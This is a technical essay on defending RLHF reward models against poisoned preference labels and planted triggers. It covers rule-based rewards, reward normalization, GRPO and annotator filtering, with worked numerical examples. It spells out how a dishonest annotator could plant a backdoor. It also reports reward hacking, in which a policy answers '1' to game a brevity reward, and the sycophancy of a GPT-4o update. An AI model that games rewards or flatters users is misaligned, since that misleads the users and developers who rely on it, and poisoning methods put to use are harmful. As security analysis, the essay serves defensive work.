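$$\Delta = \sum_i w_i\big(\phi_i(x,y_{\text{refusal}}) - \phi_i(x,y_{\text{harmful}})\big)$$

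be what the rules add to it. The hinge loss for the pair is $\max(0,\, 1 - g - \Delta)$.

Suppose first that the learned reward already ranks untriggered pairs correctly, with a gap of +3.0. The loss on those pairs is zero even when $\Delta = 0$, so nothing in the fitting pushes the rule weights above zero. When the trigger appears, the learned gap drops to -2.0, the rules add nothing, and the harmful answer scores higher.

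If a helpful-only reward model prefers the harmful answer by 0.5, the rules must add at least 1.5 to bring the loss to zero. Adding 1.5 makes the untriggered gap +1.0. Under the trigger, the gap is -2.0 + 1.5 = -0.5, so the harmful answer still wins by 0.5.

In practice, the weights are fitted on many pairs at once, so the pairs with the most negative learned gaps determine how much reward the rules must add. If another pair with the same features had a learned gap of -2.5, the rules would have to add 3.5 to every pair with those features, and the refusal would score higher even with the trigger present. The last column of the table assumes the same idealized policy training as the ensemble example.

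| Learned gap, no trigger | Rules add | Total gap, no trigger | Total gap, trigger | Refusals under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 | -2.0 | 55% |
| -0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | -0.5 | 85% |
| -0.5, with a harder pair in the data | 3.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 | 98% |

Even where the rules fail to reverse the ranking, they make the harmful answer less common. The table also shows that when the learned reward is better, the rules have less to correct, so their fitted weights are smaller and they offer less protection from a trigger. OpenAI deliberately tunes these weights so that the rules affect the final score no more than necessary, leaving the learned reward to judge qualities such as writing style.

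Triggered prompts might have a visible effect on the fitted weights. A trigger must appear in the prompts used for policy optimization to reach the policy, and Mu and colleagues fitted their weights on those same safety prompts. Without any penalty on large weights, even one triggered pair with a gap of -2.0 would push $\Delta$ up to 3.0. But they used a weight decay of 0.05, which pulls weights towards zero. In a simplified version with a single feature, where all untriggered pairs have a gap of +3.0 and the decay is treated as a quadratic penalty, the weight settles at 20 times the share of triggered pairs. The weight is 0.2 when 1% of pairs contain the trigger and 1.0 at 5%, and it overcomes the gap of -2.0 only above 10%. A developer who fits the weights on a small sample might not include the trigger at all, and Mu and colleagues found about 300 prompts per response type sufficient.

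Giving the rules more weight would help. Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer down to -1 for a disallowed one, and the same weights multiplied by ten. In the running example, the smaller set adds 2.0, which exactly cancels the triggered gap, and the larger set adds 20. With medium-sized policies, quality fell only slightly, from an F1 score of 94.1 with fitted weights to 93.1 with the smaller set and 92.9 with the larger.

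In one run, they ignored the learned reward on safety prompts and scored those answers by the rules alone, which gave an F1 of 92.7. In that design, a poisoned learned reward cannot directly affect the score of any answer to a prompt in the safety set, however large the reward gap its trigger produces. The attacker would need to keep the prompt out of the set, for example by wording the request so that the moderation model that selects safety prompts misses it.

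### What the attacker loses and keeps

Rule-based rewards make Rando and Tramèr's attack much harder to carry out in its original form, because their annotator poisons human safety labels and the helpful-only pipeline has none. An attacker who labels helpfulness data would have to slip harmful prompts into a dataset that is supposed to contain none. Developers could also use the moderation model that finds safety prompts to remove them from that dataset.

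An attacker could instead put the trigger in harmless prompts and consistently prefer full answers to refusals. These labels would be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The reward model might learn to favor compliance whenever the trigger appears, even on harmful requests. Mu and colleagues' plots suggest that little would counteract this, because their helpful-only reward model did not separate good refusals from disallowed content. This is speculation, and when Rando and Tramèr attacked a single topic, the effect rarely spread to others.

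Rules also have no effect on subjects they don't cover. None of the 21 propositions concerns products or companies, so a helpful answer with a gratuitous compliment to Coca Cola gets the same feature values as one without it. The difference $\Delta$ is then zero whatever the weights, and only the learned reward can separate the two answers. One proposition penalizes padding in hard refusals, but no rule limits the length of an answer to an ordinary question, where RankPoison's longer answers would burden users most. A developer could add rules against endorsements or padding, but would have to think of them first. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a trigger through the training prompts alone, with less than 2% poisoned data. They left the rule-based verifier unaltered, which suggests that correct rules don't protect behaviour they don't score.

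### Rules that are themselves learned from labels

A rule-based reward is protected from poisoned labels only if its scores aren't learned from labels. The rule scores for Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, were learned from raters' labels. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how the researchers gave Sparrow 23 rules, such as not to offer financial advice. Each rater tried to get the agent to break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a rule reward model, which estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule. They normalized its score and added it to that of a preference reward model.

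Trained this way, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of probing conversations. But each rater both wrote the user's side of the conversation and labeled it, so they were in almost the same position as Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator. A rater could use a trigger in every conversation and report that no rule had been broken.

Rules with few honest labels would be easier to poison, because a handful of false labels would make up a larger share of their data. Glaese and colleagues collected less data on sensitive subjects to protect raters' well-being, and they think this is one reason Sparrow did worse on rules about stereotypes and medical advice. Sparrow's reward also averages over all 23 rules, so a violation of one rule, even if predicted with probability 1, lowers the average by only about 0.04 before normalization.

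Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, use rules instead of human labels to train an ordinary reward model. They had GPT-4 draft 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each preference pair, a selector picks the five rules on which the two responses differ most, while giving some weight to relevance to the prompt. A language model scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. In January 2025, the reward model trained on these labels led the safety ranking of RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

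No annotator can lie in this pipeline, but the labels exist as a dataset that someone could alter before training, and the finished reward model would reproduce the changes. Mu and colleagues avoid this step by giving the grader's scores directly to the policy. Choosing the rules with the largest differences could also backfire. If a trigger fooled the judge badly on one rule, the large difference would make that rule more likely to be selected, and it would then count for a fifth of the score instead of a hundredth. (Li and colleagues didn't test this.)

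In newer systems, a language model often writes a list of criteria for each prompt, usually called a rubric. Preference labels can influence these rubrics too. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes inferring rubrics from preference pairs and keeping only those whose predictions match the human labels. If a pair contained the trigger and had a reversed label, this filter would discard a correct rubric and keep one that favored the harmful answer.

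*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that writes criteria and then scores a response against them. During training, the model earns a reward for each judgment that scores the preferred response above the rejected response's average score. Reversing the label therefore rewards the model for scoring the worse response higher. The criteria make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, but the label still determines what it learns.

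### When the grader is wrong

Even with sound rules, the grader can misread an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer cares about, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ collects the grader's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. A policy trained on $J$ can raise its reward by increasing $B$ alone. Nobody has to plant such a bias, though an attacker who knew of one could write prompts that help the policy find it.

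Developers have begun to repair these weaknesses before training, although the three methods described here address accidental faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes alternating between writing poor answers that a rubric would reward and revising the rubric to catch them, which gave the best trained policy in 13 of 15 settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on the median score from several frontier models. The median was meant to reduce noise, but it would also limit the influence of one compromised model, as it does in a reward model ensemble. *C2* (2026) reports that low-quality rubrics can make a reward model less accurate than it would be with no rubric, and that a model trained to discard misleading rubrics copes better.

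The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attacks on the judge's training data and on its instructions. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the training data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to score answers from 1 to 5, with a trigger planted in some of the training examples. Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the score of the attacker's answers. When 10% was poisoned, toxicity judges passed toxic prompts as safe more than 80% of the time. An attacker who couldn't change any training scores, and only added the trigger to answers that already deserved top marks, still inflated later scores by 20%.

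A backdoor of this kind would defeat the rules in the running example. If the grader gave the triggered harmful answer the same marks as the refusal, $\Delta$ would fall to zero and the gap would return to -2.0. Weight fitting couldn't correct the error unless the fitting data contained the trigger. OpenAI's grader is less exposed than the judges in *BadJudge* because Mu and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned, helpful-only model that they did not train on graded answers. But the same model writes the synthetic answers, so poisoned fine-tuning data could affect both the comparisons and the scores.

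Tong and colleagues found that an attack's success fell unexpectedly to nearly zero when they averaged the parameters of a poisoned judge that scores single answers with those of a judge that compares pairs. The merged judge stayed accurate. This is more encouraging than the rough calculation for weight-averaged reward models, in which averaging members that share a backdoor leaves it intact. However, the result may not hold for those models, because their members usually learn the same task, whereas the merged judges had learned different ones.

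An attacker may be able to bias a judge by changing only the wording of its rubric, as Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) did in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rubric after seeing examples of the judge's supposed mistakes. The benchmark examples were real mistakes, but on the target subjects the researchers presented correct judgments as errors. They did not tell the model this, and it tried to improve the rubric throughout. They kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark examples, so the rubrics would have passed an ordinary check. The judge's accuracy on the target subjects still fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and policies trained by DPO on its labels acquired the same bias.

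Reporting correct judgments as mistakes is label poisoning of the data used to refine the rules instead of the data used to train a reward model. A developer who revises rubrics automatically from user votes or annotators' complaints could be exposed to it even if no insider edits the rubrics. Mu and colleagues' pipeline is better protected against this because the researchers labelled the 518 tuning examples and adjusted the grader's prompts by hand. Ding and colleagues also tried adding correctly judged examples to the judge's prompt, combining several judges, and validating on more than one benchmark. All three measures reduced the drift without eliminating it.

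## Reward normalization and the weighting of combined rewards

Developers often rescale scores from reward models and graders before the policy trains on them, mainly to keep training stable and to make rewards on different scales comparable. Rescaling can't restore a ranking that false labels have reversed, because it uses only the scores. But it does change how strongly the policy trains on that ranking, and one popular method can make a barely reversed ranking count as much as a strongly reversed one.

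### Whitening and clipping

Whitening subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a batch of scores and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$r' = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

The mean cancels out of any reward gap, so whitening divides the gap by $s$. In the running example, the poisoned gap of -2.0 becomes -1.0 if $s = 2$ and -4.0 if $s = 0.5$. Since $s$ is always positive, the harmful answer still gets the higher reward.

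For *Llama 2*, Meta converted the score from its combination rule from a 0-to-1 scale with the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then whitened it. On the original scale, two scores can differ by at most 1, and 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly the same. After the logit, they become 4.6 and 6.9. The conversion removes a limit on how much reward an extreme score, poisoned or not, can produce.

Meta whitened the rewards to increase stability and balance them properly with the KL penalty. Dividing every reward by $s$ has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the penalty's weight $\beta$ by $s$. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, far below the value of 1 used in the earlier calculations. With a whitened gap of -1.0 and $\beta = 0.01$, ideal training would multiply the odds of a refusal by $e^{-100}$, leaving practically no refusals when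 the trigger is present. Real training stops long before that point. Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. With such a weak penalty, the length of training probably limits the effect of a poisoned reward more than the penalty does, which fits Rando and Tramèr's result with a second epoch of PPO.

Extreme poisoned scores can also weaken the honest ones. Suppose a batch of 512 responses, the size Meta used, contains five triggered responses that score 30, while the other scores have mean zero and unit variance. The five raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 3.1, so whitening shrinks every clean gap in the batch to a third of its former size. (This assumes that the developer computes $s$ from a single batch. Meta doesn't specify which scores it used.)

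Clipping deals with extreme scores directly by cutting off anything beyond a chosen limit $c$:

$$r' = \max\big(-c,\ \min(c,\, r)\big)$$

No gap can then exceed $2c$ in either direction. With $c = 1$, the poisoned scores of -0.5 and 1.5 become -0.5 and 1.0, so their gap shrinks from -2.0 to -1.5, while the clean gap shrinks from 3.0 to 2.0. Clipping never reverses a ranking, but it can produce a tie if both scores lie beyond the same limit. Because each prompt can have its own zero point, the developer has to center the scores for each prompt before clipping.

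Clipping would be most useful in an ensemble that averages its members' scores, because one poisoned member with extreme scores can outweigh four clean ones. If the developer clips each member's scores at ±2 before averaging, the poisoned member's gap can't fall below -4. If the four clean members each have a gap of +3, the mean gap is at least +1.6.

PPO's own clipping step, for which Meta used a threshold of 0.2, acts on changes in the policy's probabilities, not on rewards. It removes the incentive to shift those probabilities past a limit within a batch of updates, and it slows training on a poisoned reward no more than on a clean one.

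### The log-sigmoid transformation

Clipping treats everything beyond the limit as equal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a smoother limit, which they derive from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to some reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. They want the trained policy to favor responses in proportion to this probability, raised to a power that sets the strength of training. Since ideal training on a reward $u$ weights each response by $e^{u/\beta}$, the reward that achieves the goal is

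$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost in step with $r$. Above it, $u$ flattens out and never exceeds zero. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

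For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". In the running example, if the reference is the refusal itself, the refusal always gets $\log\sigma(0) = -0.69$. The harmful answer can't get more than zero, so its lead can't exceed 0.69, however extreme the poisoning.

| Reward model | Raw gap | Transformed gap | Refusals, raw reward | Refusals, transformed reward |
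|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +3.0 | +2.4 | 99% | 99% |
| Poisoned | -2.0 | -0.57 | 55% | 84% |
| Poisoned, extreme | -20 | -0.69 | 0% | 82% |

The last two columns use the same idealized training as the earlier tables, with $\beta = 1$. A lower $\beta$ removes most of the benefit. At 0.1, the policy trained on the transformed reward would refuse only 3% of triggered requests even in the milder case. Wang and colleagues did use smaller penalties with the transformed reward than with the raw one to move the policy equally far from its starting point. Best-of-N selection gains nothing from the transformation, because it preserves the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

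The protection also depends on scoring the reference under the trigger. If the developer instead uses a fixed reference of 2.0, the refusal's clean score, both triggered answers fall below it. The transformation is closer to linear there, and the gap is -1.6 instead of -0.57. There is also no limit on how far an attacker can push down the refusal's score. The same could happen if the trigger is new to the model that estimates Wang and colleagues' reference for helpfulness, the 85th percentile of scores for each prompt.

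Their experiments included no false labels planted by an attacker. They trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used PPO to optimize a policy based on PaLM 2. Two separate evaluators preferred the policies trained on transformed rewards at every distance from the starting policy. Those policies also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or advising users to consult a professional. Centering the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of zero did worse than the raw reward. A developer who wanted this protection would therefore need a sensible reference for each prompt.

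The transformation also helps when a developer adds several rewards. A sum of raw rewards lets a very high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A sum of log-sigmoid rewards is the log-probability that the response is good on every criterion, if judgments on the criteria are independent. The table applies both sums to the helpfulness and harmlessness scores from the earlier section on separate models, with the refusal as the reference for both.

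| Poisoned model | Gap, sum of raw rewards | Gap, sum of transformed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Helpfulness only | -3.0 | +1.7 |
| Harmlessness only | -3.0 | -0.9 |
| Both | -8.0 | -1.3 |

A poisoned helpfulness model can no longer outweigh a clean harmlessness model, because it can favor the harmful answer by at most 0.69. A poisoned harmlessness model still gives the harmful answer the higher total, though by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues found that the transformed sum produced policies with more balanced helpfulness and harmlessness scores than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. They set the reference values from the starting policy's typical scores, so the table's figures illustrate the method rather than reproduce their setup.

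### Normalization within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales rewards much more aggressively. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $n$ responses, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely.

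Take a triggered prompt with eight responses, of which seven are refusals with equal scores and one is a harmful answer that scores higher by $g$. The mean lies $g/8$ above the refusals' score, so the harmful answer is $7g/8$ above the mean. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,g/8$. Dividing gives

$$A_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{7g/8}{\sqrt{7}\,g/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

and $g$ has disappeared. A reward model that prefers the harmful answer by 0.02 produces the same update as one that prefers it by 2.0.

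Implementation details change this result slightly. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version that uses the sample standard deviation, which lowers the advantage to about 2.47, and adds 0.0001 to the denominator to prevent division by zero. That constant would begin to matter only for gaps of around a thousandth or less. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

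A harmful response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are harmful. If $m$ of $n$ responses are harmful and the scores are otherwise equal, each harmful one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$, which falls from 2.65 for one in eight to 1.0 for four in eight. The attack would therefore reinforce each harmful response most strongly early in training, when such responses are rare. But the group must contain at least one harmful response, because a group with identical rewards produces no update. If the policy refuses nine times in ten, 57% of groups of eight would contain a harmful response, compared with fewer than 1% if it responds harmfully once in a thousand tries.

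In real groups, refusals differ in wording and score. If the seven refusals' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, a harmful answer that scored 0.02 above their average would get an advantage of only about 0.09, while one that scored 2.0 above it would still get 2.55. So GRPO magnifies a weak poisoned preference only when the reward model barely distinguishes between the other responses, as would happen if the model wrote the same short refusal every time.

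*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides the nearest evidence that this magnification matters. It analyzes ordinary reward model noise and shows that dividing by the standard deviation turns very small differences between responses into values of order one. Removing the division improved performance when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. By inference, consistent poisoning could do more harm than noise of the same size, because noise partly cancels over many updates and a consistent preference does not.

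Some developers leave out the division, which makes the harmful answer's advantage $7g/8$. That is 1.75 for a gap of 2.0 and 0.0175 for a gap of 0.02, so weak poisoning produces only a small advantage. *GDPO* (2026) found that leaving out the division did not improve convergence or final performance in its setting, which combined several rewards, so a developer might see little reason to do so.

Amplification doesn't help an attacker if the reward model ranks triggered pairs inconsistently. Rando and Tramèr's reward models at 0.5% poisoning still ranked many triggered pairs correctly, and GRPO would amplify those correct rankings along with the wrong ones. Amplification might lower the poisoning rate an attack needs if the reward model's preference under the trigger were small but consistent, but their accuracy figures can't show whether it was.

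### What has been tested under GRPO

The three full RLHF poisoning experiments used PPO or best-of-N selection, and nobody appears to have repeated them with GRPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning, but only because it defines GRPO as a method without a learned reward model. GRPO's formula applies equally to learned rewards, and false labels can then affect training through the reward model, as they do under PPO.

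Attackers can also bypass labels. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralized training, in which participants contribute their own responses to a shared group. The attackers inserted malicious text into responses that still earned a high reward for a correct answer. Because GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response, training reinforced the malicious text along with the solution. The experiment shows that group normalization doesn't stop planted behavior, though the attackers controlled whole responses and a dishonest annotator doesn't.

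In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a test with flipped preferences. They wanted to train a policy when only some answers have known rewards, so they used true rewards for 20% of the queries and had a small neural network predict right-or-wrong rewards for the other 80%. To see how much prediction errors matter, they reversed each predicted reward with a fixed probability, left the true rewards intact, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using eight responses per group.

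Reversing a reward with probability $p$ multiplies the expected difference in reward between answers predicted right and wrong by $1 - 2p$, shown in the second column.

| Predicted rewards reversed | Remaining signal | Average score on ten benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 68.10 | |
| 30% | 0.4 | 67.38 | -0.72 |
| 50% | 0 | 67.09 | -1.01 |
| 70% | -0.4 | 58.10 | -10.00 |
| 90% | -0.8 | 47.10 | -21.00 |

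The losses at 30% and 50% are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.62 points for the unaltered method. Luo and colleagues attribute the small losses to the true rewards and to the comparison within each group, which dilutes isolated mistakes. At 50%, however, the predicted rewards are no more accurate than coin flips, yet the policy scored 67.09, compared with 62.72 for a policy trained on the true rewards alone. Some of the benefit of the extra queries must therefore have come from something other than correct rewards, which makes it harder to attribute the robustness to GRPO.

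The experiment doesn't test poisoned labels. Luo and colleagues reversed rewards independently for each response, after the reward predictor had already learned from correct data. A reward model trained on false labels would make the same mistake for all eight responses to a triggered prompt, leaving no correct scores in the group comparison. The true rewards also covered a random fifth of the same kinds of queries, whereas an attacker would choose a trigger that no trusted data contains. Luo and colleagues say systematic bias is outside the scope of their study.

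The rows above 50% are more relevant. In those rows, the predicted rewards mostly point the wrong way, and the policy lost 21 points even though a fifth of the queries had true rewards. A successful backdoor would create similar conditions, but only on triggered prompts, so the average score on ordinary benchmarks would barely change.

### How normalization divides influence between rewards

When a developer adds several rewards, the written weights alone don't determine how much each one counts. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that if the rewards are normalized only after they are added, those with the highest variance can dominate the result. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this in a system with two rewards, one on a much larger scale. The larger-scale reward dominated the training updates by roughly a factor of ten, while the other had almost no effect.

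A new reward can therefore weaken an old one even when the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the developer adds an uncorrelated reward with a standard deviation of 3 and whitens the total. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$, so whitening shrinks every gap in the primary reward to 32% of its previous size. Even a new reward on the same scale as the primary one would cut those gaps to 71%. Rule weights fitted to raw reward scores would also lose their intended balance if the developer later rescaled only one part of the sum.

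An attacker who can make a reward model's scores more extreme gains influence in the same way. *GDPO* normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results with the chosen weights, and normalizes again across the batch. The table compares the two orders of operations for the group of seven refusals and one harmful answer. A clean reward scores the refusals 3.0 higher than the harmful answer, a poisoned one scores the harmful answer higher, and the two have equal weight.

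| Poisoned reward's preference for the harmful answer | Harmful answer's advantage, add first | Harmful answer's advantage, normalize first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | -2.65 | 0 |
| 2.0 | -2.65 | 0 |
| 20 | +2.65 | 0 |

(The last column leaves out the final normalization across the batch.) Normalizing each reward before combining them keeps an extreme poisoned reward from dominating the total, but it also gives a negligible poisoned reward as much influence as the clean one. The outcome then depends on the developer's weights. If the clean reward has even slightly more weight, the refusals score higher in all three rows, which is a good reason to give the most weight to the reward with the most trustworthy data.

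That works only where the trusted reward differs between responses. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* notes that a reward that is constant across a group contributes nothing to the advantages. A clean harmlessness model might give eight polite answers about soft drinks almost identical scores. If the scores were exactly equal, a poisoned helpfulness model that scored the answer praising Coca Cola slightly higher would alone determine the update.

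*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) puts 0-or-1 rubric scores and unbounded reward model scores on a common scale by normalizing each reward with a mean and standard deviation computed before training from the supervised model's responses. These constants stay the same as the policy changes, so they don't adjust for an attack that appears only later. If the sampled responses contained no trigger, a poisoned score of 30 would be just as many standard deviations from the mean of ordinary scores after rescaling as before.

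One reward can displace another even when both are well scaled. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) combines a primary reward for correct answers with an easier auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity. It proves that in a simplified model with two binary rewards, GRPO ends up favoring the behavior that reliably earns the easier one, whatever the policy preferred at first. In one example, when asked for the remainder of a large power, a small Qwen model stopped working through the problem and just answered 1, which was wrong.

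Adding a brevity reward to the correctness reward caused a 4-billion-parameter model's performance to collapse, with a pass@4 score of 0.220. This means roughly that at least one of four attempts was correct on 22% of problems. Normalizing each reward separately led to the same kind of collapse. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. A gate that counted brevity only when the answer was correct raised the score to 0.581.

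Such a gate might also limit the effect of a poisoned auxiliary reward, which would not count on responses that the primary reward rejects. But the method chooses the primary reward automatically, by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. A backdoored reward model behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so this test could easily select it as the primary reward.

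### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added user votes as a reward signal, which weakened an existing safeguard in a production system. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behavior. The update also changed memory and used fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

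This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and its post gives no weights, normalization method or results from training without the votes. The dilution calculated above is one way a new signal could have weakened the primary one, but a change in the written weights would have had the same effect. OpenAI also thinks that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the votes may explain only part of what happened.

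How the update passed its tests is as relevant to poisoning as how it was trained. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among their measures, so they partly judged the policy by the same kind of feedback it was trained to win. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time.

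OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and could see by that Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of users. A backdoor planted through votes would not have appeared in those conversations until someone used the trigger.

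## Filtering and relabelling preference data

To filter or relabel preference data, a developer needs a way to tell a false label from an ordinary difference of opinion. Developers usually compare the label with another source, such as other annotators' labels or a reward model's scores. This check is only as reliable as that source, which the attacker may also have influenced.

### Several annotators per pair

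The simplest check is to have several people label the same pair and take the majority label. According to *Command A*, Cohere uses at least three annotators per pair for its agentic preference data, in which a model completes tasks with tools.

Voting can greatly weaken a trigger attack. In the running example, honest annotators choose the refusal about 95% of the time. Suppose a dishonest annotator writes the trigger into a prompt and votes for the harmful answer, and two honest annotators then label the same pair. The harmful answer wins only if at least one of them also votes for it, which happens 9.75% of the time ($1 - 0.95^2$). The other 90% of triggered pairs get the correct label, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about +2.2 under the trigger, compared with -2.0 in the original attack. The original attack worked because nobody else labelled prompts containing the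 trigger, whereas with voting, honest annotators label them too. Even with two accomplices among 40 annotators assigned at random, the gap would be about +1.8.

Majority voting gives less protection when the two responses are close in quality. If honest annotators are equally likely to prefer either response, one dishonest annotator out of three gets the label they want 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Voting also multiplies the cost of labelling, which may be why developers don't use it everywhere. Cohere says that annotators rate both responses to a prompt for its general instruction-following data, but doesn't mention a vote.

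### Checks on individual annotators

A developer can also compare each annotator's labels with the others'. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so someone who reversed every label would agree with colleagues only 27.4% of the time, and fifty shared pairs would be more than enough to detect this. An annotator who reversed one label in ten would still agree 68.1% of the time. Telling 68.1% from 72.6% with reasonable confidence (three standard errors) takes about 880 shared pairs, which is most of the roughly 1,060 pairs that each of 40 annotators would contribute to a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's.

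At that cautious rate, poisoning 5% of the dataset would take 20 of the 40 annotators, but poisoning 0.5% would take only two. Agreement checks therefore make it hard to recruit enough annotators for Rando and Tramèr's full attack, but still allow the smaller attack that made their reward models unreliable.

Honest annotators differ from one another, which these calculations don't account for. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that in one public dataset, reward models did much worse on labels from users with at most a secondary education, unless the models had trained on those users' labels. Almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, which was meant to make the sample less educated. A check that flags unusual annotators could exclude such a group and still miss a careful saboteur.

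If an attacker changed labels on the annotation platform after annotators had clicked, asking the annotators to confirm their choices would catch very little of the tampering. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI responses and, on a fifth of the trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps. When they missed one, they justified the choice they hadn't made as quickly and at the same length as their real choices.

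The participants also agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. At that level of agreement, it would take about 150 shared pairs to detect even an annotator who reversed every label.

### Cohere's two-stage dataset

*Command A* describes relabelling in production in unusual detail. Cohere trains its reward model in two stages. The first uses about 4 million pairs that Cohere considers lower quality, labelled by an ensemble of reward models. The second uses about 350,000 high-quality pairs, whose labels come from the strength of human preferences, from ensembles, or from fixed values for the most trusted data. When an ensemble's label conflicts with the human one, Cohere moves the pair to the first stage.

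Suppose a dishonest annotator prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. An ensemble that has never trained on such labels scores the refusal higher, so the pair drops to the first stage and the ensemble's label replaces the false one. But if the ensemble has already learned the backdoor, its label matches the false one, and the pair stays in the high-quality data. The protection therefore depends on where the ensemble's training data came from, which Cohere doesn't specify. An ensemble trained before the attacker was hired would filter the attacker's first batch well, but later batches less well if some of the first batch got through.

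Relabelling leaves an attacker fewer pairs to poison. Human labels have no direct effect on the 4 million relabelled pairs, so only the high-quality set remains as a target. A 5% poisoning rate there means 17,500 pairs, and 0.5% means 1,750.

Cohere generates many of its instruction-following prompts synthetically, so an annotator who rates responses to them can't add a trigger. But Cohere also asks annotators to improve the better response if it falls short of the top rating, and it uses their rewrites in preference pairs. A dishonest annotator could therefore add praise for a company to the preferred response without reversing any label. Cohere trains both the reward model and the language model on these pairs, so filtering only the reward model's data would still let poisoned pairs reach the language model.

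Cohere's reward model scores 92.7% on RewardBench, but that benchmark uses ordinary comparisons. The company reports no test with false labels and no comparison with a reward model trained without relabelling.

### Removing pairs with high loss

A filter based on the training loss takes less compute. The loss is highest on the pairs whose labels the reward model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives these probabilities for the running example.

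| Label | Clean filter | Filter trained on the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal preferred, no trigger | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Refusal preferred, trigger | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Harmful answer preferred, trigger | 0.05 | 0.88 |

A poisoned filter passes the false labels that a clean filter would catch. It would also throw out the honest labels on triggered prompts, which could have counteracted the attack.

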